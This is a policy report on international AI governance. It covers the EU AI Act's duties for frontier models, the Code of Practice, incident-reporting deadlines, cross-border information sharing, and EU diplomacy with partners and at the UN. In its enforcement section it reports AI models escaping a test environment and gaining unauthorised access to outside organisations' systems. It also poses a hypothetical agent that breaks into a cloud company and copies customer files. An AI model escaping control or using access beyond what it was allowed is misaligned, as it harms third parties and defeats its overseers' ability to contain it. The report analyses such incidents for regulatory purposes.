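The report gives countries that disagree about regulation a common account of the evidence. The second edition warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test scores alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It also leaves open whether today's safeguards will work for more capable systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. In the joint tests, scores moved by several points when a tester rewrote the instructions, which also suggests that scores alone are an unreliable guide.

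### What testers in Europe can see

A European institute can run an open model such as Llama or Gemma on its own computers, repeat every test and study the model's internal workings. The first two joint tests and the hacking strand of the third used only open models, so several countries could work on the same ones.

Testers of a closed model usually see only its inputs and outputs. Adan and colleagues stress that this is not enough for many rigorous audits, and that developers decide who gets access and in what form. If a closed model refuses to help with a virus, a tester without deeper access may not be able to tell whether it could have helped.

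Testers have the least access to models that companies have not released. None of the reports on the joint tests mentions an unreleased model, and membership of the network does not entitle an institute to see one. Each government must obtain its own access, by agreement or by law. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that it can measure what a model can do before the company trains it to refuse requests. The network's members plan to share results from such national tests only "as appropriate", so the AI Office and INESIA learn CAISI's findings only if the Americans choose to share them.

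## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models as experience to share, 2024 to 2026

Most members of the International Network can test a closed model only if its developer agrees, and they cannot order the developer to fix any problems they find. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to a model and require changes to it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found evaluation bodies in eleven of the twenty, of which only the AI Office could act on its own findings. Governments that want similar powers can learn from how the EU chose the models it regulates, what it asks of their developers and where its rules have proved unclear.

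### The compute threshold and the four duties

Developers can estimate whether a model has passed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations with a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which three institutes ran in the first joint test, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 3.8 × 10^25 training operations, nearly four times the threshold.

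A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users, so a company that trains more efficiently may still be subject to the rules. According to Schwab and colleagues, only the EU and South Korea combine a capability trigger with a power to designate models. Fifteen other jurisdictions define the models they cover by a written description or by the kind of content the models produce.

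Article 55 gives the developers of systemic-risk models four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks on it, and document the results.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, including those that arise while the model is still in development.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible remedies.
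4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on against attackers.

The article does not explain how much testing is enough or how many days "undue delay" means. The Code of Practice answers such questions.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, which came out in July 2025. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern general-purpose models generally. The third, on safety and security, is only for developers of models with systemic risk. These developers must always consider four dangers: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

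The risk tiers a company sets for each danger must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's present abilities. For hacking, a company might set a first tier at exploiting known flaws and a second at finding and exploiting new ones without help. It decides in advance which safeguards each tier requires. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. The company chooses the tiers itself but must justify them to the AI Office.

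Testing begins during development, with lighter checks at points the company sets in advance. Before release, the company prepares a full report on the model for the AI Office. The Code also covers "human uplift" tests, which measure how much more people can do with a model than without it. These tests are probably the most direct way to find out whether a model helps an amateur make a weapon. Schwab and colleagues found only two provisions on such tests in their sample, one in the Code and one in a British document.

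The company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it cannot find anyone qualified. This goes further than most countries' rules. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in the sample, 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Outside evaluators complain that their access is inconsistent and that developers give them days rather than weeks to do their work.

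The Code's minimum security standard is protection against insiders and non-state outside attackers. Companies decide for themselves which other attackers to expect, so a developer could meet this minimum and still have its model stolen by a foreign intelligence service.

The deadlines for incidents depend on the harm, and run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
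|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Schwab and colleagues found no rule outside the EU and its members that links the severity of an AI incident to a deadline. The Code is weaker on near misses, because the company itself judges whether one matters enough to report to the AI Office.

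### Who signed and what signing means

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developers were on the first list.

The code contains Europe's most detailed rules for frontier models, but it binds only the companies that sign it. A company that refuses to sign still has the four duties of Article 55 and must show the Commission how it fulfils them by other means. Signing does not prove compliance. Under the Act, a company is presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The 2026 simplification package removed the Commission's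 power to make a code valid for every developer, on the ground that codes "have limited legal effect", as Schwab and colleagues report.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office's new powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that the Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

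The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the companies, describes the requests from their side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models.

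Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 11 September the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports.

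It is unclear how far these powers apply to models still in the laboratory. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and a company could rely on that exclusion. But Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks that stem from development. Applying the Act before release better fits its purpose of preventing harm, since a model that breaks into another company's computers does the same damage whether or not it has been released. Lawmakers elsewhere could avoid the dispute by stating that the duties begin with training.

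The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not list hacking itself. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

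Some of these problems arise because lawmakers wrote the Act before AI agents were in wide use. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. An agent can find new tools and adapt its plans from one hour to the next, so a regulator that checks only occasionally may miss the moment when it becomes dangerous. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that governments can easily pay for the expertise that closer supervision would need.

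### What the simplification package delayed

The Council of the EU gave final approval to the package, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 June 2026. It changed three main sets of dates:

- Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
- Rules for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.
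- Systems already on the market received until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

The package kept August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. However, under the original Act, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The package also added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or sexual images of children.

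The delay happened partly because governments and standards bodies were not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market supervision. A country that copies the Act's high-risk rules will also need inspectors and standards, and may want them in place before it sets a date for the rules to apply.

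### Three legal routes to regulators outside the EU

Under Article 78, everyone who applies the Act must keep what they learn confidential. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists the interests this protects, including trade secrets, national security and criminal proceedings. Paragraph 5, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, permits but does not require the Commission and member states to share confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries". The exchange must be necessary and respect trade and other international agreements, and the two sides must have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

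A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for failing to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure to a regulator. Publishing a model's weaknesses can help attackers and competitors, while disclosing them to officials bound by secrecy carries much less risk. Clearer rules would also help foreign regulators, because developers are more likely to accept disclosure abroad if they know exactly who will read their reports.

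Under Article 39, a laboratory outside the EU may certify products under the Act if its country has an agreement with the Union and the laboratory meets equivalent requirements. The EU already has agreements with Japan and Canada to accept each other's tests of certain products, and could negotiate to extend them to AI. But the article covers high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices. Frontier models do not go through this kind of certification, so a Canadian laboratory could not clear one for the European market under Article 39.

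Technical standards need no agreement between governments. According to the introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. European standards bodies can adopt texts from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where Japan and Canada also have a vote. If ISO agreed on how to test a model for hacking, the EU could recognise the method in its law and Japan could refer to it in government contracts. This is the most promising of the three routes for frontier models, but also the slowest, because no such standard is ready.

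### An American incident and what Tokyo and Ottawa may learn

Suppose a Californian developer has signed the Code and sells its model in the EU. Its staff then discover that an agent running on the model has broken into a cloud company's systems and copied files belonging to Japanese and Canadian customers.

| Day | What happens | What Tokyo and Ottawa may learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer traces the break-in to its model | Whatever the developer tells them; the G7 code encourages it to share |
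| 5 | The first report is due at the AI Office, as for any serious cybersecurity breach | Confidential details if an Article 78(5) arrangement exists; otherwise a general warning at most |
| 6 to 14 | The AI Office asks for documents and can involve member states' authorities | The same; a member state with its own arrangement can also share |
| 15 | A report is due in California if the incident meets that state's definition | Nothing automatically, since the report goes to the state's emergency office |
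| 33 | The first four-week update is due | The update, under the same conditions as the first report |
| 50 | The developer resolves the incident | A public account, if the developer or the AI Office publishes one |
| 110 | The final report is due | Its confidential findings, again only under an arrangement |

If the agent had also caused serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, the first report would have been due on day 2. The conditions for sharing it would have been the same.

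Neither Japan nor Canada could demand the report under an AI law of its own. Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report serious incidents of this kind in Canada, and in Japan they found such duties only within government and its procurement. The cloud company might have to notify Japanese and Canadian privacy regulators of the leaked files, but it may know nothing about how the agent escaped its developer's control.

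Who receives the report also matters, because Article 78(5) refers to regulatory authorities and the AI safety institutes in Tokyo and Ottawa have no enforcement powers. On a strict reading, the Commission would have to send the report to a ministry or another regulator, which could then consult the institute if the arrangement allowed it. Canada also has a 2017 agreement with the EU on protecting classified information, which might cover any part of the file that the EU had classified. But a company's trade secrets are not classified merely because they are valuable.

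Once Japan and Canada are parties to the Council of Europe's AI treaty, it would give the EU another reason to share information with them, but the governments would still need to protect the developer's secrets. The quickest improvement would be a confidentiality arrangement that names the receiving office, sets a deadline for passing on urgent reports and lets technical staff read them. Given the judgment on the Swiss contribution, the Commission would probably need approval from the Council of the EU to sign even a non-binding arrangement.

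### Bradford's five conditions

European rules can also spread without any exchange between officials. In 2012 the law professor Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". Companies may apply an EU rule worldwide because that is cheaper than keeping two versions of a product, and other governments may then copy the rule. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect, and frontier models meet some of them better than others.

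The EU has about 450 million mostly wealthy consumers, and few global companies want to lose them, but some will give up part of the market. In 2024, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models that can read images excluded people and companies based in the EU. If developers are willing to leave Europeans without their best models, the large-market condition holds only in part.

The AI Office has strong legal powers but a small staff. It hires outside help, including the American evaluator METR for methods of assessing loss of control. It can probably question every major developer, but it would struggle to examine every new model closely.

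A company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the weaker ones too. Of the laws discussed here, the EU's has the lowest compute threshold and the highest fines. But California goes further on openness by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Under the Code, companies mostly send these documents to the AI Office and are expected to publish only summaries.

A company cannot move its European customers abroad to avoid a rule, as a bank can move money. The Act applies to a model placed on the EU market wherever its developer has its headquarters. But a developer that keeps a model for its own researchers in California has no European customers to lose. The condition that a rule's targets cannot move away therefore fails for some of the models that matter most for AGI.

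Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on whether developers can easily limit compliance to Europe. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full documentation, because the expensive part, training, is already done. Iradukunda replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. Both are partly right, because a company can easily withhold a risk report from non-Europeans, but data it removed before training is missing from the model everywhere. Safeguards added later fall between these cases. Developers already give the American testing centre CAISI versions without the usual refusals, so they could also vary refusals by country if the savings justified it.

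The effect should thus be strongest for changes made early in training and weakest for paperwork and unreleased models.

### What other governments have adopted

Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, from Brazil and Britain to Kenya and Taiwan. They chose places that matter to AI governance but host no frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions with monitoring, and serious incident reporting. They coded each relevant provision, recorded where they found none, and had outside experts check the results for every jurisdiction.

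The study found 101 relevant instruments with 382 provisions. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of provisions were in binding law. Six of the 136 evaluation provisions were binding, and only two of those, Article 55 of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law, applied to the company that built the model. The study's abstract mentions only the EU's provision, but its detailed findings include South Korea's. No jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding rule in force requiring a model's provider to report serious incidents.

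This is poor evidence for a Brussels effect on frontier models. Other governments have taken up the Act's category of high-risk uses, but none has adopted its class of general-purpose models by name. The method even favours the EU, because the researchers acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the AI Act. The search also ended three days before enforcement began, and some governments may copy rules only after seeing them enforced.

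*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) looks at companies, comparing South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt by applying the same business scenarios to their existing laws. It distinguishes four ways the Act can affect an African company: the Act may apply directly, a European customer may write requirements into a contract, the company may need evidence of good practice to win European business, or a regulator at home may start asking questions. If a European lender relies on a credit score produced in Lagos, the Nigerian company may need to document its data and tests even if it has no office in Europe.

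These are plausible routes for European influence, but the scenarios are hypothetical and don't establish how many companies have changed their behaviour. The study also treats important rules for high-risk AI systems as applicable from August 2026, although the simplification package had postponed them. Nearly all its examples concern companies that use AI in banking or recruitment. Such companies could spread European record-keeping practices across Africa without affecting how anyone trains a frontier model.

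### Laws that resemble the Act and laws that reject it

| | Compute threshold | Deadline for incident reports | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| South Korea | 10^26 | None in its AI law | 30 million won |
| Japan | None | None in its AI law | None |
| Brazil (bill) | None | Left to later rules | 50 million reais in the Senate's text |
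| California | 10^26 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 10^26 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

South Korea's law comes closest to the European design, with binding duties for developers and a compute threshold. But its threshold is ten times higher, its largest fine is only about $20,000, and it does not mention catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. A separate, voluntary guideline recommends that financial companies report AI incidents to their supervisor.

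Brazil's bill follows the EU in sorting AI by risk and would require providers to report incidents. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and it was still in committee in the lower house when Schwab and colleagues finished their search. Chile's government drafted a text closely modelled on the AI Act. Universities, companies and civil society all opposed it at hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Both cases suggest that it is easier to draft bills based on European ideas than to pass them.

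Japan chose to promote AI with a law that has no penalties, and relies on guidance for the rest. This may be less of a rejection of the AI Act's approach than it looks. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and a 2026 guideline imposes tests on those who sell generative AI to the government. But a frontier developer that does not sell to the Japanese state can ignore that guideline.

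California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, focus on the most capable models and leave out most of the AI Act's other subjects. Like the Code, they rely on incident reports and each company's own safety framework. All three texts build on practices that large developers had already promised in Seoul, so the resemblance does not prove that the states copied the EU. The definitions of harm differ. California's "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so the break-in in the example might be reportable in the EU but not in California.

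The AI Act indirectly influences Switzerland, which has almost no rules of its own for general-purpose models. An expert review in Schwab and colleagues' study attributes this lack of rules to reliance on the Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. Swiss users may benefit from safeguards that developers build for users in the EU, but Swiss officials have no say in those safeguards and no right to see the underlying reports.

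### Exporting rules while loosening them

The simplification package made it harder for the EU to make its case to other governments. The researcher Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues set out to test, argues that repeated delays have weakened the Act and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. He thinks countries without a leading developer should focus on how people use AI within their borders. Kenyan or Brazilian ministers could reasonably ask why their countries should accept the burden of rules that Europe has postponed for itself.

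When it proposed the changes, the European Commission replied that it was learning from the first stage of the Act. It said consultations in 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges that need to be addressed" for the law to succeed, and it planned to accompany the amendments with practical help, such as a service desk for companies. After the agent incidents, Regnier insisted that the Act was "fully enforced".

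Regnier's claim is true of the duties for general-purpose models but not of the whole Act, since most rules for high-risk uses do not yet apply. The Commission's case for the delay is reasonable where standards and inspectors were missing. Its case for removing the power to extend the Code to every developer is weaker, because that change permanently removed a tool for supervising companies that refuse to sign. Governments abroad have mostly copied the rules for high-risk uses, which Europe has delayed. Apart from South Korea, hardly any of the countries in Schwab and colleagues' study have adopted the duties for general-purpose models, which the AI Office now enforces.

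## Digital partnerships and the UN dialogue, June 2025 to July 2026

The EU can seek support for its approach in talks with other governments, without waiting for them to copy its laws. Between June 2025 and July 2026 it did so with individual countries, most of them rich democracies, and at the United Nations, where all 193 member states have a seat.

### The International Digital Strategy

The plan behind these talks is *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025), which the European Commission and the High Representative issued jointly on 5 June 2025. Its aims are to make European technology companies more competitive, improve the security of the EU and its partners, and shape global rules and standards. Competitiveness comes first, and it is also the main focus of the passage on AI. The Commission wants to attract investment and leading scientists, help trusted partners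 set up "AI Factories" (supercomputing centres for AI developers), and share models for work on climate, health and farming. On rules, it promises to support a "global level playing field for trustworthy AI".

The strategy relies mainly on five instruments:

- Trade and technology councils, with India and, until its meetings stopped, the United States.
- Digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, whose own summit with the EU followed in October 2026. Ministers meet in a council about once a year.
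- Digital dialogues, a less ambitious kind of talks, with Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Australia and the Western Balkans.
- Digital trade agreements, which are binding. The EU had signed one with Singapore in May 2025 and finished negotiating another with South Korea.
- A "Tech Business Offer", which packages European networks, software and AI with training and finance for partner countries.

The Commission also planned to connect the partnerships into a single network and to use them to agree positions before meetings of the UN, the G7 and other bodies.

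The European Commission's *Annex to the Joint Communication to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), a list of planned actions, includes work on the safety of general-purpose models. By then the AI Office had signed an arrangement on AI safety with Singapore and begun exchanges with the safety institutes of Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia. The Commission also wanted to pursue AI safety with India and Canada. The annex gives the timetable for all of this only as "continuous", so readers can't tell from it whether the work is late.

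### Talks with single countries

| Partner | Body and latest meeting up to July 2026 | Advanced models on the agenda? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Digital Partnership Council, 1 December 2025 | Yes, under a separate arrangement | AI safety arrangement of 2024, including joint testing |
| Japan | Digital Partnership Council, 5 May 2026 | AI safety in general | Promise of an AI safety arrangement |
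| South Korea | Digital Partnership Council, 28 November 2025; leaders' summit, 10 June 2026 | Evaluation of AI safety in general | Plan to explore accepting each other's product checks |
| India | Trade and Technology Council | AI safety, as a topic to pursue | Plan for a semiconductor training programme |
| Brazil | First council due by mid-2027 | AI in general | New partnership; free flow of personal data |
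| China | No AI body in the strategy | No | None on AI |

Singapore's arrangement comes closest to dealing with frontier models. According to *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), it links the AI Office with the country's safety institute at Nanyang Technological University, and one of its goals is to better understand how to evaluate advanced AI. The two bodies are to exchange expertise and test models together. *EU-Singapore*, a note from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), dates the signing to 2024. Both bodies then ran models in the International Network's joint test of July 2025, but in different strands, so it is hard to say what the bilateral arrangement added. The European Commission's *Joint Statement of the second meeting* (2026) lists "AI and language models" as one of several subjects when ministers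 met that December.

Japan has a much fuller programme with the EU, but less of it concerns advanced models. The EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026) covers topics from submarine cables to video games but does not mention frontier or general-purpose models. The two sides committed to signing an arrangement on AI research and safety, which the EU-Japan Centre's *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips* (2026) also describes as not yet concluded. Japan and the EU will also try to understand each other's AI laws better, seek common positions at the UN and encourage more countries to join the Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima process.

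The Japanese talks produced more on online platforms than on AI. Japan's communications ministry and the Commission's technology department now have an arrangement to cooperate in enforcing their platform laws. The AI Office has no such arrangement with a Japanese regulator for AI. An arrangement that met the AI Act's confidentiality rules would let the Office share incident reports, which would be more useful to Japan than another statement of shared values. Joint research has also moved faster than joint supervision. On 30 July 2026 Japan signed an agreement to take part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, according to *Signing of the Agreement for the Association of the Government of Japan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026).

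Member states can start their own dialogues. Germany and Japan agreed in October 2026 to start a high-level dialogue on AI, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*.

South Korea ought to be the easiest partner for work on frontier developers, because its AI law already requires them to evaluate their models, but its talks with the EU have concentrated on other areas. According to European Interest's *EU and the Republic of Korea reinforce tech and digital cooperation*, the two sides will explore mutual recognition of conformity assessments, the checks that some AI products must pass before sale. A Korean maker of medical AI could then complete its European assessment at home, but recognition would not cover frontier models. The two sides also plan to work on evaluating AI safety, which could matter more if it covers the largest models. Digital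 Policy Alert's *European Union and Republic of Korea issued joint statement* (2025) notes that personal data can already flow freely in both directions.

The India annex covers training semiconductor engineers in more detail than AI safety, which it mentions in a few words. The EU and Brazil upgraded their digital dialogue to a full partnership in June 2026. Digital Watch's *EU and Brazil strengthen cooperation through new Digital Partnership* lists AI among the partnership's subjects, along with data, connectivity and online platforms. The first council is to draw up a joint roadmap within a year. The EU and Brazil had already recognised each other's data protection in January 2026, creating an area of free data flows with about 670 million consumers. The EU and Japan had likewise done this in 2019, before forming their partnership.

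The strategy does not plan any AI talks with China. The annex mentions the country in connection with illegal goods on Chinese online marketplaces, and as one of six participants in a regular meeting of governments and chip makers. That meeting currently deals with the semiconductor industry's problems, but it could become useful for AI because any system for counting AI chips would need both governments and chip makers. European officials mostly meet their Chinese counterparts on AI in larger forums such as the UN.

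### What Parliament wants from trade policy

The European Parliament tried to give these scattered talks a common purpose in its resolution of 20 May 2026, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026). The resolution does not bind the Commission, but negotiators have reason to consider it because Parliament can reject many trade agreements.

Parliament proposes two levels of rules. All countries would accept a "global minimum floor of protections against the most serious risks". A smaller coalition of like-minded partners would go further and faster on safety, transparency and fundamental rights, with regular talks between regulators and joint investment in computing and testing. Parliament does not define the most serious risks or set a threshold for them. It also wants the World Trade Organization to set up a working group on AI, and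 the Commission to revise the EU's export controls so that they cover advanced AI more fully.

The resolution is most specific about access for regulators. Digital trade agreements commonly bar governments from demanding a software company's source code as a condition of market access, with exceptions for some official purposes. The scope of those exceptions matters to the AI Office because the AI Act allows the Commission to request access to a model, including its source code, when evaluating it. Parliament therefore wants trade agreements to preserve the technical access regulators need to enforce the Act.

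It also wants civil society and independent researchers to have access to source code and algorithms. This will be much harder to obtain, because a developer would fear that code shown to dozens of outside groups would soon reach its competitors. Testers also need more than source code, which reveals little about whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack. To find that out, a regulator has to test the model itself. A trade agreement that protected access to code but not to models would leave open the more important question of whether regulators can run those tests.

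### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political declaration on digital technology, by consensus. In it they promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion among governments. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Commission had been unenthusiastic about new bodies, and in its strategy it promised to defend the Compact's achievements while "ensuring non-duplication of efforts".

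Some duplication followed anyway. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year mandate. The Dialogue has a mandate for only two sessions, according to the Brookings briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

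The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. More than 170 countries sent representatives, and over 4,200 people took part, according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). They discussed the opportunities and effects of AI, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights.

The more than 1,500 written submissions received beforehand showed a division that will make agreement difficult. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. A country with few data centres and no AI developers has good reason to ask for computing power before it asks for controls on models built elsewhere. The EU would probably have to offer something on capacity-building to get support on safety.

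### What the EU asked for in April, May and July

The EU spoke for all its members at two preparatory meetings in New York and then in Geneva. The EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), of 8 April, was mainly about how the Dialogue would work. The EU wanted it to bring existing initiatives together, spend less time on set speeches, and have a follow-up mechanism to track whether countries applied the principles they agreed on. The EU listed safety among many other subjects and singled out the protection of children, but did not mention frontier models or AI agents.

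The EEAS's *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), dated 14 May, went a good deal further. The EU said agentic AI raises "new and distinct challenges around accountability, oversight, and control" and asked the Dialogue to give it explicit attention. It also argued that "trust cannot rest on self-assessment or voluntary disclosure alone", and wanted countries to agree on common methods for auditing, certifying and evaluating high-risk AI systems. The G7 code lacks such methods.

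The EU also proposed a "baseline of shared binding principles and guardrails", but it did not suggest negotiating a new text. Its main example was international human rights law, which already binds states. It placed AI agents under capacity-building, with the stated task of preparing institutions for them, although the Dialogue had a separate heading for safety. It suggested holding thematic consultations and informal working groups open to everyone before the second session in May 2027.

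Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's technology department, told delegates in Geneva that frontier AI was reaching capabilities "unimaginable only a few months or even weeks ago", according to the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). He said recent developments had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". He also warned against a race to the bottom and insisted that the scientific panel be free of outside pressure.

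Viola did not mention several of the EU's earlier requests, which concerned AI agents, independent assessment of AI systems, the binding baseline and the follow-up mechanism. Viola said success would depend on greater clarity about opportunities and challenges, and on participants' willingness to keep working together. The setting may partly explain the omissions, since a short speech has less room for detail than a working session. Even so, governments that had not followed the preparations heard the weaker version of the EU's position.

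Viola offered in general terms to share Europe's experience, but the EU did not use any of the three meetings to propose a capability threshold or a common deadline for reporting incidents, even though its own Code of Practice deals with both. Such proposals would have made "information-sharing" concrete by specifying who reports what, to whom and how soon.

### The panel's first report and the two AI powers

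The panel presented its first report to the delegates in Geneva. As Tanner and colleagues summarise it, the panel found that the amount of software work AI agents can do is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. If that pace holds, the amount will grow roughly three- to sixfold in the ten months between the first Dialogue and the second. The panel also said this is difficult for governments, which need evidence to act but may find it is too late once the evidence is clear. It documented harms that have already occurred, including severe mental health problems linked to chatbots that flatter their users.

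Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's work. That fits the EU's wish for an independent source of facts, but leaves the choice of measures to a Dialogue with one session left. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press on 8 July that the report does not establish the panel's independence.

By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Neither government treated Geneva as the main place to settle AI policy. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. It had put more effort into its own summit in Washington that June, where it and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. At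 that summit, the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

China's main initiative came in Shanghai later in July, when 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese officials present it as an open body, rather than an exclusive club, that will help countries build their own AI. The experts at the Brookings discussion were unimpressed, noting that no Western and few African countries had joined. At least one thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models. Those models do help, which explains why China's offer appeals to governments that cannot afford American services.

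### How European experts rated the forums

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of what specialists expect from international bodies. It used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that is meant to bring out disagreements among experts without pushing them towards a consensus. Of the 203 people invited in spring 2024, 29 took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, with some answering both. Most came from universities, think tanks, the Commission and Parliament, and hardly any from industry. They rated statements about AI policy on five-point scales and explained their answers in writing.

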